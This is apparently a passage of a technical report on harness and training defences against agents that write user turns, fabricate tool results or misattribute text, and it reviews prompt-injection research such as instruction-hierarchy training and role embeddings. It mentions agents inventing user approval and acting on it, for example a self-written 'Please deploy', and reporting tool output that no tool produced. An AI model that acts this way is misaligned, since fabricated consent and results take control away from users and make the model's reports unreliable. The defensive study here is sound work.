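Software can also set a token's probability to zero before it picks the next one. The other probabilities grow in proportion. If b is the banned token, every other token x gets

P′(x) = P(x) / (1 − P(b))

Suppose a model has just finished its answer and assigns a probability of 60 percent to the end-of-turn token, 30 percent to the user tag and 10 percent to everything else. Banning the user tag raises the probability of the end-of-turn token to about 86 percent. But if the user tag had 90 percent and the end-of-turn token 5 percent, the ban would raise the end-of-turn token only to 50 percent, and half the time the model would write something else, possibly the user's message in ordinary characters.

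For this reason, ending generation at the forbidden tag is usually safer than banning it. GLM's template already uses the user tag as its end-of-turn token, so banning that tag would remove the model's normal way of stopping.

The right rule depends on the template. With Llama, the harness writes the role header before each reply, so the model never has to generate the tokens that enclose a role, and the software can stop generation at any of them. OpenAI's format is more complicated because the model starts new messages itself, and "user" is also an ordinary word that the model must be able to use in its answers. The rule therefore has to apply only directly after a start marker, where the next word must be "assistant". This also blocks forged tool messages, because they have the tool's name there.

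OpenAI distributes a library whose parser tracks the role, channel and addressee of the current message as each token arrives. A harness can use the parser to stop generation as soon as the role is anything but "assistant".

A check like this should catch nearly every turn that a model opens with special tokens, and it shouldn't interfere with normal replies. It can't catch a request that the model writes inside its own message, and it doesn't change how the model interprets the conversation.

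### Tool calls in a fixed form

Constrained decoding applies the same idea to a whole grammar, allowing only tokens that fit a set pattern. *Structural Tag Usage*, a guide to the XGrammar library, gives the example of a weather call that begins with a marker naming the function, continues with data that must include a text field called "city", and ends with a closing marker. The model can't interrupt the data to write a sentence about the weather.

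Some patterns allow free text, which could go on forever. Inside a tagged section, XGrammar automatically stops the text at the section's end marker if the text format and the marker are both defined as strings or both as tokens.

The developer can prevent the model from inventing a tool's result by writing a grammar that permits nothing after the tool call's closing marker. A grammar can also require the model to call a tool, but then the model has to call one even when the user only says thank you. Nor can a grammar ensure that the model chooses the right city, since one that accepts London will also accept Manchester.

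The best evidence that the form of a tool call matters is Gurram's comparison, in which one model called tools much more often through a dedicated format than through plain-text labels. OpenAI warns that describing the required structure in the prompt influences gpt-oss models but doesn't guarantee that they follow it, and tells developers to enforce the structure by building a grammar and applying it during sampling.

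### Markers that users can't type

These rules work only if the software can distinguish a real marker from an imitation. Special tokens make this possible, as long as the software encodes user input as ordinary text.

Deleting the characters is riskier. Someone can type a marker with a second copy of it in the middle, and removing the inner copy joins the two halves of the outer one, so the software would have to repeat the deletion until nothing changed. Deletion would also damage legitimate messages, such as one from a developer who pastes in a chat template and asks why it doesn't work.

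Tool output and the model's own replies need the same treatment. If a harness saves the conversation as plain text and converts it to tokens again for every call, a user tag that the model typed as ordinary characters could become a real one on the next call. Developers have reason to guard against this, because Cursor's staff found Claude copying tags from its prompt into its output.

Encoding typed role tags as plain text adds almost no overhead and prevents anyone from forging them. But text can still imitate another role's style, and style outweighed the tag in the probe experiments by Ye and colleagues.

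### One token for a call, another for an answer

The harness uses OpenAI's call and return markers to determine whether to run a tool or wait for the user. The table follows an example from OpenAI's documentation, in which the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and begins where the model starts generating text. The numbers are the markers' positions in the vocabulary.

| Step | Writer | What goes into the string | What the software does next |
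|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Start marker (200006), the word "assistant" | Calls the model |
| 2 | Model | Channel marker (200005), "analysis", message marker (200008), "Need to use function get_current_weather.", end marker (200007) | Lets the model continue |
| 3 | Model | Start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "commentary" with the weather function as addressee, constrain marker (200003), "json", message marker, the location San Francisco | Lets the model continue |
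| 4 | Model | Call marker (200012) | Stops the model and runs the function |
| 5 | Harness | Start marker, the function's name with the assistant as addressee, channel marker, "commentary", message marker, "sunny" and 20 degrees, end marker | Adds a new generation prompt and calls the model |
| 6 | Model | Channel marker, "final", message marker, the answer, return marker (200002) | Stops the model and waits for the user |

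The risky point is step 4. If the model writes the ordinary end marker instead of the call marker, the software lets it continue, and it could write step 5 itself with a made-up temperature. The rule about role words would catch this, because the function's name isn't "assistant". If the model wrongly writes the return marker, the software waits for the user, who gets neither a real weather report nor an invented one.

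The constrain marker in step 3 indicates what type of data follows, but the software still needs a grammar to enforce it. According to vLLM's *harmony utils*, the program has a function that looks up the tokens that end an assistant's action, so developers don't have to copy the token numbers by hand. These safeguards would still fail if the list of end tokens were wrong.

Llama's template makes a similar distinction. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the guide to that model's prompt format, describes an end-of-message token for when a tool result should come next and an end-of-turn token for when the model has finished. Tool output comes back under a separate role called "ipython". Llama 4 keeps these roles, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* notes that its template still uses the name "ipython" for tools.

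For tools that developers define themselves, however, Llama writes the end-of-message token only if the system message contains the line "Environment: ipython". Without that line, a tool call ends with the same token as a finished answer. The harness then has to tell the two apart by their text, and it could run a call that the model wrote only as an example for the user.

Meta's own sample outputs contain two errors that no end token can prevent. In one, the model writes a program to check whether 7 is prime, and the last line includes a comment giving the output as "True". The comment is correct, but the model wrote it before any interpreter had run the program. In the other, the user asks about San Francisco, the tool returns a high of 76 degrees, and the final answer reports that temperature for Menlo Park. Menlo Park is probably left over from another example in the guide, but a real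 model could make the same mistake with every token in the correct place.

### Examples that teach the model to wait

All of this depends on the model writing the right marker, which it learns from training examples. OpenAI advises developers to end each finished reply in their training data with the return marker. Stored conversations use an ordinary end marker instead, so a model trained on them unchanged would learn to write a marker at which the software doesn't stop.

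Developers can also train models on examples of the situations that seem to cause trouble. In one example, a tool fails and the assistant reports the failure. In another, a background task finishes while the assistant is waiting for the user to answer a question, and the assistant reports the result and keeps waiting. Too many such examples could produce an agent that asks permission for everything. No public experiments seem to measure how many invented approvals this training prevents.

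Penalties for invented results have a similar trade-off. A larger penalty c for a rejected answer discourages invention, but a scorer also rejects some honest answers. If it rejects a fraction f of the correct ones, and an accepted answer earns 1 point, giving a correct answer earns on average

(1 − f) − fc

Admitting that the data is unavailable earns 0. With f = 0.1, a correct answer is worth 0.8 points when the penalty is 1 and 0 points when the penalty is 9. A penalty above 9 would train the model to withhold answers it has.

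The scorer therefore matters more than the size of the penalty. Gurram's rule about unsupported numbers would make a bad scorer, because most of the answers it blocked were correct. Checking the log for whether a tool ran would be more reliable, but it would miss a made-up value in an answer that also contains real ones.

### Ranking the roles

The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the more trusted role when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024, ranking system messages as most trusted, then user messages, then tool output. OpenAI used the method for GPT-4o mini. In a later independent test, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an existing attack that hides instructions in data still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 for success on two benchmarks. *A Critical Evaluation* contrasts these results with the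 earlier claims for the method, which relied on handwritten attacks that Wallace and colleagues didn't fully describe.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, present OpenAI's successor. They define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting with the highest role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

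If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user only asks for an answer in French, the model should comply.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as never writing a certain word. Each task came with a short program that checked the reply. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tried them on its current version, and revised them based on the results. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the attacks got harder to resist.

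Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a $510 bounty shared among those who succeeded at a given task. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each reply, lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1 percent. These results are strong because the attackers could adapt, which many tests don't allow. The protection isn't complete, though. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

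The training made the model worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a score estimating how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. When the training left out examples that penalize needless refusals, helpfulness on safety tests dropped from 77 to 61 percent.

One of the attacks on the trained model resembles role confusion. The attacker puts a fake system message inside a lower-ranked message and uses it to claim authority. Guo and colleagues report that training made the model more resistant to this kind of attack, including examples it hadn't seen before. So training can make a model less likely to obey text that imitates another role, at least when the model didn't write that text itself.

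Invented approvals are harder for a hierarchy to handle because they may not conflict with anything. Dwyer hadn't told Claude never to publish his article, so "Please deploy" was compatible with what he had said. Guo and colleagues' procedure would keep those words if they counted as an instruction from any role. The hierarchy helps only if the model's earlier text can't count as an instruction and the model recognises that text as its own.

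Researchers have paid little attention to where the assistant belongs in the ranking. Guo and colleagues train models to rank only system, developer, user and tool messages. OpenAI's format ranks the assistant below the user and above tools, while *IHDec* (2026), which deals with long conversations, gives the assistant's earlier replies less authority than the system message. None of this work tests whether a model acts on an approval that it wrote itself.

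### Marking the role of every token

A role tag marks a message only at its edges. Another approach changes the model so that every token carries its role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, do this at the first step inside the model, where each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. They train one extra list for each of four roles (system, user, data and the model's output) and add it to the token's own:

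e = e_token + e_role

The word "delete" then enters the model as different numbers depending on whether the user or the model wrote it. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, the four roles add only 16,384 parameters to about 8 billion.

In the most relevant attack that Wu and colleagues tested, a document contains a fake answer to the user's request, followed by a new instruction. This text resembles the end of the assistant's turn and the start of another user turn, much like the text an agent invents when it continues past its own message. With ordinary training data, Llama-2-13B resisted the attack in 4.8 percent of cases when plain words separated the parts of the prompt, in 7.2 percent with special tokens, and in 40.4 percent with the role embeddings. Training on examples of similar attacks raised resistance to 100 percent with special tokens alone, so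 the embeddings could not improve on it. Against variations that the training hadn't covered, the embeddings raised average resistance from 82.9 to 90.3 percent.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark the role by rotation instead. Their method separates instructions from data, meaning text that the model should process but not obey. It leaves the embeddings of instructions alone, splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers, and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

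(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation turns a pair such as (3, 1) into (−1, 3). It is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotated embeddings mean. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six models. The standard design already had special tokens around each part of the prompt and an explanation of which part was which.

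| Test | Where the attack is | Standard design | Role embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | Document | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA, code | Document | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | Document | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| StruQ, new attacks | Document | 45 | 51 | 36 |
| TensorTrust | User's message | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Gandalf | User's message | 56 | 53 | 47 |
| Purple | User's message | 73 | 75 | 70 |
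| RuLES | User's message | 72 | 75 | 72 |

Averaged across models, ASIDE did at least as well as the standard design on every test without making the models noticeably less useful, but it was far from a complete defence. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the new StruQ attacks, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse than with the standard design.

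Wu and colleagues found that role embeddings had a clear benefit over special tokens, while Zverev and colleagues found almost none on average. The explanation in the prompt may have made the second comparison harder, and the training settings also differed. Each team got the better result for its own method, so a test by a third group would be useful.

Zverev and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why rotation might work better. They trained probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were perfectly accurate at the start with both role embeddings and ASIDE. In later layers, accuracy with role embeddings fell to about the level of the standard design, but it stayed higher with ASIDE. When the researchers gave the tokens of a hidden instruction the embeddings of a normal instruction, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. This shows that the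 rotation affects behaviour, which the probe results alone couldn't establish.

If the signal fades on its way through the model, a developer can also renew it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a trained list of numbers for the role at every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the activations of token i at layer j, kᵢ is the token's rank, and Sⱼ is the layer's table of role signals. Three ranks add about 0.4 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, an increase of 0.005 percent. Attacks that automatically search for the most effective wording had success rates 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods.

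Later designs combine these ideas. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second trained table of role vectors to Wu and colleagues' embeddings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the embeddings with new special tokens for five levels of authority. Its software works out each token's level by reading those special tokens, so a misplaced one would give all the text after it the wrong role. (The position gap that Wang and colleagues propose for separating system and user messages could suffer from the same kind of error.)

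All these methods were designed to separate instructions from data, and their tests provide little evidence about whether models write user turns without being asked. Both Wu et al. and Zverev et al. tested only single exchanges, so the model never read its own earlier replies. Kariyappa and Suh give system and user instructions the same rank, but give the model's responses a different one.

The methods could still help with misattribution. The harness tracks which tokens the model generated, so it could mark a typed "Human:" and everything after it as the model's output, even if the text reads like a user's message. Li and colleagues' edits suggest that such a mark could affect attribution, since changing the activations that distinguish the roles changed which messages a model identified as its own. To find out whether the mark helps, someone would have to train a model with a separate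 output role and test it on long conversations that contain invented approvals. Even if it did help, it would change only how the model processes text and wouldn't stop the model from writing an invented approval.

Developers who use Claude or GPT through an interface can't try any of this, because it requires changing the model itself.

### Knowing when not to call the model

The harness is the only part of the system that every developer can change. The easiest improvement is to avoid generating text when it is the user's turn.

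If a conversation ends with an assistant message, Hugging Face's standard text-generation tool by default treats that message as a reply the developer has prefilled, so it removes the end token and has the model continue. If the message was "Shall I commit this progress?", the model may write the user's answer, because in most documents an answer follows a question. A harness can avoid this by recording that the agent is waiting for the user and holding back background notices until the user replies, but the agent can't do other work in the meantime.

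### A record of who wrote what

The harness receives typed messages, model output and tool results through different routes, so it can record the source of each piece of text when it arrives. This record should be separate from the role, because Claude Code puts a lot of text that no person typed in the user's role. The record should also be impossible to overwrite, unlike the saved conversation in which OpenClaw replaced a user's message.

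A log lets software check claims about who wrote what without asking the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from inventing or misreading anything. When an agent writes "you told me to delete it", the harness can search the messages the user typed. This works easily for exact quotations, but a person or another model has to judge paraphrases. The main drawbacks are storage and privacy, since a complete log keeps everything the user has typed and every file the agent has read.

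### Receipts for tool runs

The log can also show whether a tool ran. Each time the harness runs one, it can issue a receipt with a signature that the model can't produce:

t = MAC(k, n, tool, arguments, output)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short string that depends on all of its inputs. The harness keeps the key k secret from the model, and n is a number unique to that run, so nobody can present an old receipt as new. If the model's answer includes the claim that the folder contains budget.xlsx, the harness looks for a receipt for `ls`, recalculates t and compares it with the receipt. With a 128-bit code, a guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

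Within a single program, a signature adds little because the harness can look up the run in its own log. A signature becomes useful when a result arrives indirectly, for example when a subagent passes it to the main agent or when it is loaded from a saved conversation that someone could edit.

A receipt would expose most of the fabrications in Gurram's experiment, where no tool had run. It would not flag the partial sales table in Kaynar and colleagues' study, because the tool had returned those rows and the receipt would be valid. Receipts also depend on the harness signing only real tool output, and Hugging Face's sample code could have signed its hardcoded temperature for Paris.

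The hardest part is deciding which statements need a signed receipt. An agent might write "I checked the folder and everything is fine", which contains no value to compare with a receipt. A strict harness could require every answer to cite a tool run, but it would then reject answers that need no tool. Published tests of such receipts seem to be lacking, so the case for them rests on how signatures work.

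### Approval outside the conversation

The surest protection against invented consent is to have the user approve actions by clicking a button or confirming on a phone, and to have the harness record that approval. Text alone then can't count as consent. Even if the model writes "Please deploy" repeatedly, in any role and with any tag, the harness will have no approval on record.

The details decide how well this works:

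- The approval should apply to one exact command. If the agent changes the command afterwards, it should have to ask again.
- The prompt should show the command itself and not the agent's description of it, which could be wrong.
- The agent must not be able to reach the button. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard could otherwise click it.
- A subagent should need its own recorded approval, because the main agent's instruction reaches it as a user message.

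Approval prompts interrupt users. People who accept nearly every prompt, as Claude Code's users do, may stop reading what they approve, and others turn the prompts off, as Dwyer had. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would reduce the number of prompts, but someone has to list those actions, and one that looks harmless in one project can be destructive in another.

Buttons also protect only actions that require a click. Claude took no such action when it ended the flight search in Dwyer's name, and a model may go on reasoning from a decision the user never made.

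The table shows whether each measure works against each of the three forms of role confusion. "Partly" means the measure works only in some of the cases described above.

| Measure | Unrequested user turn | Fabricated tool output | Misattribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sequence | Partly, if the model types the label | Partly, if the model types the label | No | Bug reports that it would have caught or missed |
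| Stopping at another party's role tag | Yes, for turns with real tags | Yes, for tool messages with real tags | No | How the formats work |
| Grammar for tool calls | No | Partly, if nothing may follow the call | No | Gurram's comparison of tool formats |
| Special tokens that users can't type | No | No | Partly, by preventing forged tags | How the formats work |
| Separate tokens for a call and an answer | No | Partly, if the model writes the right one | No | How the formats work |
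| Examples of waiting, penalties for invention | Probably partly | Probably partly | Unknown | No direct tests found |
| Instruction hierarchy | No | No | Partly, against text that claims a higher role | Strong tests, but only with attackers |
| Role marked on every token | No | No | Possibly | Tests on instructions and data in single exchanges |
| Log of sources | No, but reveals it | No, but reveals it | No, but reveals it | How the harness works |
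| Tool receipts | No | Partly, if no tool ran | No | How signatures work |
| Approval by button | No, but blocks the action | No | No, but blocks the action | How the harness works |
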